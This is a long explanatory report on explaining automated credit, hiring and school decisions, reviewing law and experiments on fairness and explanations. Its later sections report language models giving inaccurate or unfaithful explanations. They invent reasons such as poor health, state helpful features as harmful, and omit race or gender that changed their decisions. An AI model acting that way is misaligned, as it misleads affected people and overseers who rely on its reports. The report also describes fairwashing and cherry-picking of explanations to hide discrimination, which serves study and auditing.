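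| Factor | Shapley value | Reduction if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the lender chose two reasons by Shapley value, its notice would name late payments and inquiries. If the lender used the last column, the notice would name two different reasons, credit history and credit use. An applicant who received the first notice would have no reason to check the figure for credit use. If that figure was wrong, correcting it would help the applicant more than fixing either of the problems named.

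The last column isn't always the better guide. In the case with the missed payments and the bankruptcy, improving either one alone would make no difference, so a lender using this method would give neither as a reason. The paper proposes no single rule for factors that interact, but it argues that lenders should compare a refused applicant with someone close to the approval threshold, because the notice is supposed to explain why the applicant fell short of it. The bank researchers' illustration used a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile on each factor. That comparison could pick out an income that was high enough for approval but lower than the reference profile's.

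This matters for sensitive features because a lender could choose a method that keeps them out of its notices. Suppose a model penalises a short credit history only in applicants under 30. The Shapley method would split the penalty between age and credit history, so age might be left off the list of reasons, even though the applicant would have avoided the whole penalty if they were older. The lender could defend the method on technical grounds without admitting that it wanted to avoid mentioning age. It would be safer to require lenders to choose a method in advance, apply it to everyone and record why they chose it.

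### Are short lists of reasons less useful?

A bare list of factors seems less helpful than a threshold or advice. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested this in three experiments with about 100 participants each. Participants acted as career counsellors for students who had been refused an internship. They saw a student's ratings in four skills and an explanation of the refusal, then chose up to four courses for the student to take before reapplying.

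In the first experiment, participants had to get students accepted as soon as possible, because the students were struggling to pay their rent. Participants saw either "reason codes", which ranked the three most important skills, or a contrastive explanation, which gave one set of ratings that would have been accepted. Some courses were not available every semester, and the program that produced the explanations did not account for the timetable. In some tasks, the courses that the explanation pointed to could be completed in two semesters. In others they took three, although a different choice would have taken two.

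The second experiment compared reason codes with a bar chart of each skill's importance, and the third with two contrastive explanations shown together. In each cell, the figure for the alternative comes first and the figure for reason codes second:

| Alternative to reason codes | Students accepted | Semesters, convenient timetable | Semesters, inconvenient timetable | Preferred the alternative |
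|---|---|---|---|---|
| One contrastive explanation | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 | 74% |
| Bar chart | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 | 76% |
| Two contrastive explanations | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 | 75% |

A single contrastive explanation did not get significantly more students accepted than reason codes. When the timetable was inconvenient, it led to a significantly longer wait, because most participants followed the suggested path even when there was a faster one. Participants given reason codes were more likely to look at the timetable and work out an alternative. Still, about three quarters of participants preferred the contrastive explanation, often because it was more specific.

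Clearly more students got in when they were given two contrastive explanations rather than reason codes. They also got in sooner when one of the two paths fitted the timetable (2.13 semesters against 2.34), but much later when neither did. The semester figures include only successful applications, so the delay when neither path fitted has to be weighed against the larger number of students accepted.

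The results suggest that specific advice can go wrong when the decision-maker doesn't know enough about someone's life. Upadhyay and colleagues give the example of a borrower who is told to earn more but has to look after children. Regulation B also allows lenders to treat earnings from a second job differently from earnings from a first. If Evan took a second job to reach $42,000, some lenders might not count all of his income.

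These experiments are only indirect evidence about credit notices. The participants were advising invented students and had not been refused anything themselves, and skills in statistics or law are hardly sensitive. The reason codes also ranked the skills by importance, which is more guidance than a lender has to give. The experiments did not measure how the explanations made people feel. Still, the results weaken what would otherwise be a good argument against the American rule, that a short list of reasons is useless.

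### The right to ask in the European Union

In the European Union, people have to request an explanation. When software alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets that person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation, in a form they could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the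 result.

That would be a contrastive explanation, which is more than an American lender has to give. If a company objects that some of the information is a trade secret, it has to show that information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The court did not suggest that a company could leave something out to spare the customer's feelings.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions in which a human makes the final choice. It applies when an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems, including ones that assess borrowers or job applicants, for a decision that significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The affected person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

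The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the right in Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, which would then apply to these uses by December 2027 at the latest. A delay would affect the right in practice, because it depends on a system being classified as high-risk.

### Australia's privacy policies

Australia's new duty to cover automated decisions in privacy policies is much weaker. A policy must describe the kinds of personal information the programs use and the kinds of decisions involved, but the organisation doesn't have to explain any particular decision to the person affected.

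If Evan's lender were subject to each of these laws, he would learn very different things:

| Law | Who receives the information | What it must cover | Would Evan learn that his income was the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Refused applicants, automatically or on request | The principal reasons | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 15 | People who ask about a fully automated decision | How the system used their data to reach the result | Yes, if he asked |
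| AI Act, Article 86 | People who ask about a decision based on certain high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably, if he asked |
| Australian Privacy Act | Anyone who reads the privacy policy | Kinds of information and decisions | No, at most that the lender uses income |

A privacy policy can name a sensitive feature without hurting any individual, because it describes a general practice. "We use your age and income to assess loan applications" is less upsetting to read than "We refused your application because of your income". The policy also gives journalists and regulators something to ask about. But it can't help Evan correct an error, and it wouldn't show Nadia whether her age had counted against her.

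The duty also has large gaps in workplaces. Most businesses with an annual turnover of $3 million or less are exempt from the Privacy Act, and Dimitri's coffee shop may well be one of them. Many uses of employee records are also exempt, although this exemption does not cover the records of unsuccessful applicants.

In 2023 Australia's federal government agreed to a proposal that would let people request meaningful information about how significant automated decisions are made, but the 2024 amendments that created the privacy policy duty did not include it. There has also been a parliamentary proposal for a right to an explanation at work. Without such a right, a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination may have to go to court under the Fair Work Act before the employer must prove what its reasons were.

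## Gender shown to the people who review AI decisions

A lender can give an explanation to a reviewer as well as to the applicant. The reviewer might be a loan officer who sees the software's recommendation and can overrule it. Tact matters less here because the officer is reading about someone else. The main reason to show reviewers an applicant's gender is that it might help them notice and correct a biased recommendation. In the most detailed experiment on this, explanations that named gender helped people notice the bias but also led them to follow the biased recommendations more closely.

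### An experiment with a biased loan model

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to predict whether borrowers would repay small loans on time. They started with about 14,000 real loans from Prosper, an American lending website. The records did not include gender, because American lenders are not allowed to consider it, so the researchers assigned invented genders so that 60% of the men but only 40% of the women had repaid on time. A logistic regression trained on these records learned to rate women as less likely to repay on time.

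A second version of the model used the applicant's university instead. The university served as a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges, and this model marked down their graduates.

Each participant judged ten applicants, five women and five men. Each profile gave the loan's amount and purpose, the applicant's occupation, state and employment status, and either their gender or their university. It also gave the AI's prediction, which was favourable for three of the men and two of the women. Some participants also saw an explanation, in the form of a bar chart showing how far each feature pushed the prediction towards "complete" or "late".

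Halfway through, all participants learned that the AI accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men. They also read that this figure should be at least 80%, a threshold from American hiring guidelines. Some of those who saw universities then learned which ones had mostly female students, while others got only a general warning about proxies. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

The researchers recruited 369 Americans online and kept 350 after attention checks:

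| Feature that carried the bias | What participants learned halfway | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | The bias | 51 | 68 |
| University | The bias | 45 | 69 |
| University | The bias and the universities' links to gender | 48 | 69 |

To measure how fair the decisions were, Goyal and colleagues used gender parity:

parity = women's acceptance rate ÷ men's acceptance rate

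A parity of 1 means equal rates. The AI's own parity was 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67.

### Noticing the bias and following it

Before participants learned about the bias, explanations had these effects:

| Effect of adding explanations | Bias through gender | Bias through university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the AI as fair (five-point scale) | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Women's acceptance rate | −13 points | −7 points |
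| Men's acceptance rate | −4 points (not significant) | No change |
| Gender parity | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Accuracy | +4 points | +2 points |

When the chart had a bar for gender, participants rated the AI as much less fair, yet they accepted fewer women than participants who saw no chart. When the bar was for a university, participants didn't notice any unfairness, and they also accepted fewer women than those who saw no chart. Every group made fairer decisions than the AI would have made alone, but the improvement was smaller among people who saw explanations.

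The gain in accuracy is a poor argument for the explanations. The researchers had invented the link between gender and repayment and used it when they estimated who would have repaid, so anyone who followed the bias more closely was likely to score better.

The participants' written reasons help show how explanations could lower parity while making some people more careful. Those who saw the gender bar often wrote that they had tried to "ignore gender", which people without explanations rarely mentioned. When they mentioned gender in judging a woman, they tended to answer "complete" or "neutral". But others treated the chart as a reason to trust the AI. Suppose the explanation works as intended for two reviewers in ten, who notice the gender bar and each approve one more woman than they otherwise would, while the other eight find the chart convincing and each approve one fewer. Together,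 the ten reviewers approve six fewer women.

The scoring also affected the results, because Goyal and colleagues counted "neutral" as agreement with the AI. A participant who refused to hold a woman's gender against her, but couldn't decide about her loan, could therefore be counted as rejecting it.

The chart seems to have given participants a new prejudice about universities. One participant who saw it wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college." Participants who didn't see the chart relied on their own, often vague, opinions of the universities.

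### What changed once participants knew

Learning about the bias mainly helped participants who also had explanations. When the bias was based on universities and participants learned which ones had mostly female students, women's acceptance rate rose by 10 percentage points and parity rose by 0.16. Parity rose by 0.10 when participants received only the general warning. When the bias was based on gender, women's acceptance rate rose by 8 points, but the change in parity was not significant.

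Without explanations, parity did not change significantly in any group. Participants who learned about the women's colleges rated the AI as less fair, but they couldn't see how much the college had counted in each case.

Participants who saw explanations and were told about the AI's bias did not reach significantly better parity than those who received neither. Telling participants about the bias mostly undid the harm the explanations had done. Some still sided with the AI after being told, and one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

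Everyone learned about the bias at the same point, so practice could explain some of the change between the two rounds. The participants were not loan officers, and they judged applicants one at a time, which makes it hard for reviewers to notice when they are turning down more women than men.

### When every highlighted word concerns gender

Another experiment found that drawing attention to gender can narrow the gap. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer, and most of its mistakes followed the stereotype of male professors and female teachers.

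One group saw no explanations. For a second group, the software highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten". For a third, it highlighted words that predict gender, such as pronouns, "husband" and "dance". Everyone saw the same recommendations.

Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of the female professors for teachers, but only 22% of the male ones. Highlighting the gendered words cut this gap from 19.3 to 9.7 percentage points, while highlighting the job-related words widened it. Neither kind of highlighting significantly changed overall accuracy. Participants who saw the gendered words highlighted overruled the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* puts the increase at 4.5 percentage points compared with the job-related highlighting. The gap narrowed partly because participants who saw the gendered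 words mistook more male professors for teachers.

The two experiments seem to conflict, probably because the gendered highlighting came from a model that could use only gendered words, which made the whole explanation look suspicious. In the loan experiment, gender was one of six bars, and the others looked reasonable. Nobody has tested this directly.

Participants who saw job-related words highlighted rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 out of 5, compared with 2.54 among those who saw gendered words highlighted, although both groups received the same stereotyped recommendations. The seemingly legitimate reasons also made participants less likely to correct those recommendations, which matters for anyone considering hiding gender from reviewers.

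### Evidence from 2026

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) seems more encouraging. In this newer study, 48 Americans decided whether to grant parole to people in profiles based on real criminal records. Participants decided alone in one part of the study, with AI advice in another, and in a third with both AI advice and a chart of how biased the AI was against one racial group. The advice and the charts were simulated.

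The researchers compared how accurately each participant judged Black and white candidates. The average gap was 26.6 percentage points when participants decided alone, 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with advice and the chart. The gap between men and women shrank similarly.

But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and smaller samples tend to produce larger gaps by chance. Someone who is right 60% of the time, whatever the candidate's race, would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. These figures are close to the study's results, so the improvement could come entirely from the larger number of decisions. Daish and colleagues concluded from an earlier simulation that the unequal numbers would not matter, but this calculation suggests otherwise. The study therefore does not overturn the result of the loan experiment.

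Reviewers may also see a gap and consider it justified. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-detection models for two racial groups. When models trained separately on each group differed in accuracy, participants tended to think it fairer for a combined model to keep the difference than to remove it. A loan officer who believes that women repay less often could reason the same way. Telling that officer that an applicant is a woman would then do little to help her.

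### What disappears when gender is filtered out

It is still unsafe to delete gender from explanations, because someone has to find out whether the model uses it. The simplest way is to run a contrastive test like the one the iTutorGroup applicant ran by hand, but change the gender instead of the birth date.

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 60, using this invented formula:

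score = income in thousands of dollars + 2 × years in work − 10 if the applicant is a woman

Rosa earns $48,000 and has worked for seven years. Her score is 48 + 14 − 10 = 52, so the lender refuses. If a reviewer changes her gender and nothing else, the score becomes 62 and the lender approves.

A full explanation would include the 10 points that Rosa lost for being a woman. If the software removes every mention of gender, the reviewer sees only her income and work history. The explanation might truthfully add that an income of $56,000 would have been enough, but it wouldn't reveal that a man who had worked for seven years would have needed only $46,000. The lender still discriminates, but the explanation no longer contains the evidence, including a statement that could have counted against the lender in court, as Ingram's email did against CoreStaff.

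Someone with access to the model could still run the test, but would first need a reason to suspect gender. They should also compare scores, not just decisions. If Rosa earned $60,000, she would score 64 as a woman and 74 as a man. The lender would approve her either way, so comparing only decisions would miss the 10 points she lost for being a woman.

### The same example with a proxy

Now suppose the lender takes gender out of the formula, and the model subtracts 10 points from anyone who went to a women's college, as Rosa did. Her score is still 52, but the test gives a different result:

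| | Model that uses gender | Model that uses the college |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa's actual result | 52, refused | 52, refused |
| Change only her gender | 62, approved | 52, refused |
| Change only her college | 52, refused | 62, approved |
| Explanation after removing gender | Leaves out the lost 10 points | Still includes the college |

The second model passes the gender test because gender is not one of its inputs. A filter for gender doesn't change its explanation, so the reviewer can see that the college lowered Rosa's score by 10 points. They can recognise this as a problem only if they know what kind of college it is. The participants in the loan experiment mostly needed someone to tell them. A stricter filter that also removed colleges would hide this clue too.

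The reviewer also needs figures for other applicants. If attending a women's college lowers a score by 10 points, and 30% of the women who apply attended one but none of the men did, women lose an average of 3 points and men lose none.

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proposes a way to bring such background knowledge into an individual case. The method matches people from different groups who have the same "aptitude", meaning the ability that matters for the task, and identifies features that act as unjustified proxies. Rosa would be compared with a man who is equally likely to repay. He would almost certainly have gone to a mixed college, so he would keep the 10 points. But it is hard to decide who counts as equally likely to repay, because the lender may argue that the college is itself evidence of how likely someone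 is to repay.

### Choosing a convenient explanation

A lender that wanted to hide discrimination could do so without writing anything false, because a refusal usually has several correct contrastive explanations. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, give the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with twice the income, and leaves out that she would also have got it if she had belonged to the favoured group.

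They also list ways the bank can get a convenient explanation. It can switch to another explanation program, change the program's settings, or rerun it until it produces something harmless. DiCE, a widely known program for contrastive explanations, lets its user choose which features may appear. If the user leaves out demographic features, its explanations will never reveal discrimination.

Goethals and colleagues compare the output of ten programs for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset to show how much explanations of the same decision can differ. One program found no explanation. Another changed a single entry about the applicant's bank account, and a third changed all fourteen features, including sex.

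The bank could discriminate through the explanations alone. It could tell men to ask for a slightly smaller loan and tell women to double their income, even if the model treats both groups alike. A reviewer would notice only by comparing explanations across groups.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) calls explanations of this sort "cherry-picked". Its example is a woman who is told that she needed a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan, when being a man would have been enough. Goethals and colleagues mention well-meaning providers who hold back an explanation to avoid reinforcing a stereotype, but doubt that providers should have the power to make that choice. A language model that writes the letter can also leave out a reason without being asked to.

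### Explaining a different model

A lender can offer a substitute explanation instead of selecting among true ones. The substitute is a simple set of rules that gives nearly the same results as the real model but looks fairer. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) built a program that searches for such rules. They use "fairwashing" to mean promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values.

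A close match between the rules and the model is little reassurance that the rules will reveal discrimination. Suppose a rule based on income and work history agrees with 97% of a lender's decisions. If the other 3% are decisions about women like Rosa, the rule fails to explain the very decisions that discriminate. An auditor should therefore check which applicants the rule gets wrong.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that substitute explanations built for one set of applicants could also justify later unfair decisions about others, and carried over to other models. They concluded that such manipulation would be hard to detect in practice.

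Standard explanation software can also hide discrimination. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes research in which two of the most popular methods, SHAP and LIME, produced fair-looking explanations for a model that discriminated. It also reports a proof that fairwashing is possible even when the model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations produced afterwards and doesn't inspect the model. An auditor who wants to know whether gender affected a decision should therefore get access to the model, not just to the explanations the lender's software produces.

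### Working out an attribute that nobody mentioned

A lender that removes gender from explanations to protect applicants' privacy may still reveal it. If a loan officer reads that Rosa got 48 points for income and 14 for work history, but scored 52 in total, anyone who knows the formula and sees that explanation can infer her gender from the 10-point difference.

*Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations* (Duddu and Boutet, 2022) showed that a program can infer people's race or sex from a model's explanations even when the model never had that information. The attacker starts with records of people whose race and sex are known, submits them to the model without those two attributes, and collects the explanations, which are lists of numbers showing how much each feature counted. The attacker then trains a second model to link patterns in the explanations to race or sex, and uses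 it to guess a stranger's race or sex from the explanation for that person.

The researchers tried this on four datasets, including census, credit and criminal records, with four explanation methods. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines how many of the guesses are right with how many of the people in question the attacker finds, and has a maximum of 1. The averages were:

| | Race | Sex |
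|---|---|---|
| Model used race and sex | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Model had neither | 0.83 | 0.77 |

These scores are less alarming than they sound. If 70% of the people in a dataset are men and the task is to find the men, always guessing "man" gives an F1 score of 0.82. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks, warns that such results should be compared with what an attacker could achieve by guessing the most common group or using proxies. Duddu and Boutet checked that their attack beat random guessing, and it worked better with explanations than with the model's predictions alone. So explanations do leak some information, though the averages don't show how much.

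The risk depends on the type of model and explanation. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a study that found linear models explained with Shapley values were more vulnerable. Many credit scores come from roughly this kind of model. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no published defences against the attack.

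An explanation that reveals Rosa's gender threatens her privacy only when other people see it, such as loan officers, contractors or anyone who obtains the lender's files. A short notice with two reasons probably reveals much less about her gender than a full list of numbers. If a lender wants its loan officers to decide without knowing an applicant's gender, it has to check everything they see, including the name of the applicant's college.

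## Refusal letters written by language models

A lender that uses a language model to write its refusal letters has to decide whether to show the model an applicant's gender, race or age. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested what difference this makes. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the earlier paper about lenders that pick convenient explanations. In the new study, some letters differed by the applicant's race, sex or health even though nobody had set out to hide anything.

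### From a prediction to a letter

Producing a letter takes three steps. First, an ordinary prediction model assesses the person from data that excludes protected attributes. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Second, a program calculates a SHAP value for each feature, which measures how strongly the feature pushed this person's prediction towards or away from a refusal. SHAP values are Shapley values, the same kind of average that the Wells Fargo researchers proposed for credit notices. Third, a language model receives the three features with the largest values and writes the letter.

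The language model also gets the rest of the person's profile, the averages for people who were accepted, the predicted risk, the threshold for refusal, and a statement that the prediction did not use the protected attributes. The prompt limits the response to 250 words, and these must include advice on what to do next, which makes the response a directive explanation.

In one good example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to a German borrower who wanted to repay over 48 months, when the average for accepted applicants was about 18 months. The letter gave the length of the loan as the main reason for the refusal, correctly added that the borrower's credit history had helped, and suggested asking for a shorter loan.

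The researchers took 100 refusals from each of four public datasets:

| People in the data | What the forest predicted | Decision to explain | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loan applicants in the 1970s | Bad credit risk | No loan | Sex, age, foreign worker |
| Employees of Saudi companies | Leaving the company | No promotion | Gender, age, health issues |
| Portuguese secondary students | Failing the final year | Compulsory remedial classes | Sex, age, health |
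| American law students | Failing the bar exam | No place at law school | Gender, race |

All the decisions except the loans were hypothetical. Five language models wrote about every case: Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, and Mistral Large and Ministral 14B from Mistral AI. Each wrote one letter with the protected attributes disclosed and one with them withheld. The researchers also swapped one attribute at a time, for instance changing an applicant's race from white to Black, and kept the rest of the file the same. Any change in the letter after a swap was therefore caused by the attribute, whereas differences between two groups' letters with the attributes withheld had to come from something else in their files.

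### Disclaimers that depended on race

The letters seldom mentioned protected attributes. Outside the student data, 45 of the 46 mentions were non-discrimination disclaimers, such as "your gender and race played no role in this decision". Claude Sonnet 4.6 added most of them, in its letters to law school applicants:

| Applicants | What the model saw | Letters with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| White | Their real race and gender | 12% |
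| Non-white | Their real race and gender | 38% |
| Non-white | "White" in place of their real race | 10% |
| Non-white | No race or gender | 8% |

Among Hispanic applicants the figure was 60%. Non-white applicants' higher predicted risk of failing does not explain the difference, because relabelling them as white removed most of the disclaimers without changing the risk. So an applicant's race often led the model to say that race had played no part in the decision. A few disclaimers remained when the prompt omitted the applicant's race and gender, probably because it still stated that the prediction had not used them.

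The model's letters repeated a statement from its prompt that it had no way to check. The statement was true in the sense that race was not an input, but a proxy for race could still have counted against applicants.

Disclaimers also leave less room for other details. Letters with one mentioned 10.7% of the applicant's features outside the top three, compared with 23.6% in letters without one. The loss was smaller than these percentages suggest, because the law school data had only three such features. The 25 letters with a disclaimer made 8 mentions of these features in total, and the 75 letters without one made 53. An applicant who got a disclaimer might therefore not learn that their undergraduate grades were better than average, but they would still get the three main reasons.

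The same thing happened when the researchers compared two letters for each non-white applicant. The letters covered 14.7% of the other features when race and gender were disclosed and 28% when both were withheld. A longer word limit might solve this problem. A law school that wanted a disclaimer could also add the same sentence to every letter after the model had finished, once it had checked that the sentence was true.

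### Poor health as an invented reason

In the student data, some letters treated health as a reason for the decision. GPT-4o mini mentioned it in 28% of letters to students whose health was fair or worse, but in only 2% of letters to those in good health. When the researchers relabelled the healthy students as being in bad health, the figure rose from 2% to 44%.

Nearly half of GPT-4o mini's mentions of poor health claimed that it affected the outcome. One student read that very bad health "can significantly affect your ability to focus and perform well in school". That may be true in general, but health did not affect the prediction, as the prompt stated. Both Mistral models also mentioned health in some of their explanations.

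Peter's employer would have made this mistake by giving his wheelchair as the reason for his new duties. An Australian employer that sent such a letter might have to disprove its own stated reason in court. The models almost never made this mistake in the promotion letters, even though the Saudi data included health issues.

### Small differences in tone

To measure tone, Van den Bulck and colleagues counted the words in each letter that appear on standard lists of positive and negative words:

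tone = (positive words − negative words) ÷ (positive words + negative words)

The result is 1 if all of these words are positive and −1 if all are negative. Every model's letters were positive on average, although all of them explained bad news.

GPT-4.1 wrote slightly less positive letters to boys (0.37) than to girls (0.44). The difference was not significant when the model wasn't given the students' sex, and relabelling girls as boys lowered their score to 0.36. In a letter with 20 words from the lists, a fall from 0.44 to 0.36 means replacing less than one positive word with a negative one, which few students would notice. The score for Mistral Large's letters to younger students fell more, from 0.42 to 0.29, when the model was given their ages.

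The word lists come from research on product reviews and don't suit refusal letters well. "Risk" counts as negative, for example, so letters about "bad credit risk" score low regardless of their tone. The study found only six significant differences in tone.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) reports much more widespread differences in how models explain identical decisions to different groups. But its main test used the absolute difference between two explanations, which is never negative, so ordinary variation in wording also counts as a disparity.

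### False reasons that sound right

The language models also made mistakes about which features had helped and which had hurt. These are the results when they could see the protected attributes:

| Model | Feature values stated correctly | Direction of influence stated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% |
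| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% |

In 86% of the mistakes about direction, a feature had helped the person, but the letter gave it as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. The two small models made this mistake with more than half of all helpful features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it with 3%.

The Saudi data shows how such mistakes can affect groups unequally. Having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 letters, apparently by treating more experience as better. The mistake was unrelated to gender, but it affected women more because 53% of them had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. As a result, the model correctly described the influence of the most important feature for 70% of men but only 37% of women. A woman who read that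 she had missed the promotion because she had too little experience would be trying to fix something that had helped her.

Sometimes the list of features contained no good reason for the model to report. For a third of the students, the three most influential features all pointed towards passing. They still had to take remedial classes because the researchers had set the threshold at a 10% risk of failing. In these cases, Mistral Large and Ministral 14B presented strengths as weaknesses, and some students who had never failed a class read that they had "faced challenges in the past".

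The invented weaknesses are partly due to the prompt, which told the model to explain which features drove the decision. The correct explanation was that the school gives extra classes even to students who will probably pass. The researchers had supplied the predicted risk and the threshold, so a better prompt might have produced that explanation. Students in poorer health were given extra classes despite being likely to pass more often than healthy students were (44% against 25%), so they also received more of the invented weaknesses.

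### What withholding the attributes fixed

Withholding the attributes removed most of the differences in what the letters mentioned and in their tone, since a model that isn't given an applicant's race can't add a disclaimer because of it. GPT-4o mini continued to misinterpret work experience, because the number of years was still in the file. When the researchers relabelled younger employees as older, the model was right about their most important feature 32% of the time, almost the same as before (34%).

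Withholding the attributes made some letters less accurate. GPT-4o mini sometimes replaced a fact about a Saudi employee with the value most common among accepted employees. For example, it told people who had received outside job offers that they had few. It did this in 6 of 38 cases when it saw the protected attributes and in 20 when it didn't. The share of correct values in women's letters fell from 95.6% to 84.2%. It's hard to see why hiding someone's gender would have this effect. Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's output unpredictably, and the researchers did not test whether removing an irrelevant line would do the same.

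With the attributes withheld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences between groups. This is the best arrangement the study found, but most groups had about 50 people, so it could have missed modest differences. These two models were also the most expensive. A lender that runs a small model on its own computers to protect applicants' privacy may send them less accurate letters.

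The study reports 59 significant differences, but some overlap. A disclaimer that names race and gender counts once for each and again in a combined measure. The researchers corrected for chance findings only within small batches of comparisons, and their design produced hundreds of batches, so some of the isolated results are probably due to chance. The results on disclaimers and health are more convincing because they appear in several comparisons.

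No applicants read the letters, so the study can't show whether a disclaimer reassures people or makes them suspicious. All the letters were in English and came from one prompt template, with a single attempt per case. Another template could easily change how often disclaimers appear, and without the 250-word cap they might not displace other content.

### When the attribute counts but the reasons omit it

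Van den Bulck and colleagues knew which features had counted because a separate program made the predictions. If an employer asks a language model to choose the candidates as well as write the letters, there may be no list of features to check the explanation against. The model can then make the opposite mistake and leave out an attribute that did affect its decision.

To check whether a model's explanation leaves out an attribute that affected its decision, researchers change only that attribute, as in the contrastive test, and then read the model's reasons. In an early example, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, was more than twice as likely to choose a female candidate as a male one, but its explanations cited age, skills and traits and never gender.

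In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested newer models on real résumés from the IT industry. They changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate and asked the models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. In a simple version of the task, the models treated the groups almost equally. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

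Karvonen and Marks then searched the reasons three commercial models gave under conditions where their decisions were biased. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender. They also examined Claude Sonnet 4, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Changing the name changed its decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning for these never acknowledged race or gender.

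The experiment's prompts contained little or no description of the job, which is an important limitation. A recruiter would normally give the model a list of requirements, which might reduce the effect of a name.

### A janitor with a large income

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for unstated influences. One language model reads a few applications and suggests what might influence a decision, such as gender or a formal tone. Another writes two versions of each application that differ only in this respect. The researchers count an influence as unstated if it changes significantly more decisions in one direction than in the other, and if the deciding model cites it in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

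One study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, with between 1,336 and 2,500 applications for each task. It found 52 influences on decisions that the models did not state, which changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Some concerned traits such as fluency in Spanish. All those involving gender favoured women, and all those involving race or ethnicity favoured minorities.

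The largest effect on loans came from Claude Sonnet 4. It approved applicants described as belonging to an ethnic minority 6 percentage points more often, and cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564 wanted a loan for a motorcycle:

| | Described as Caucasian | Described as African American |
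|---|---|---|
| Comment on his income | "exceptionally high for a janitor" | "a strong income level" |
| Conclusion | Possible fraud | Able to repay |
| Decision | Refused | Approved |

It is reasonable to doubt that a janitor earns so much. If the lender sent only the refusal, the explanation would seem sensible, and the applicant might respond with payslips. But the doubt applies equally to the other version, so it can't be the whole reason for the different result, and nobody could discover this from the refusal alone.

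Such an explanation could break the American rule on credit notices even if the lender believed it. A lender cannot excuse the effect on the grounds that it disadvantages white applicants, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also protects them from racial discrimination.

The individual effects are less certain than the overall pattern. About a third of the 52 effects have confidence intervals that include zero. The model that wrote the paired applications sometimes changed more than it should have, and a quality check removed 42% of the proposed influences for this reason. The hiring task covered only software engineering, so the preference for women might not extend to other jobs.

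### Mentioning an attribute only to dismiss it

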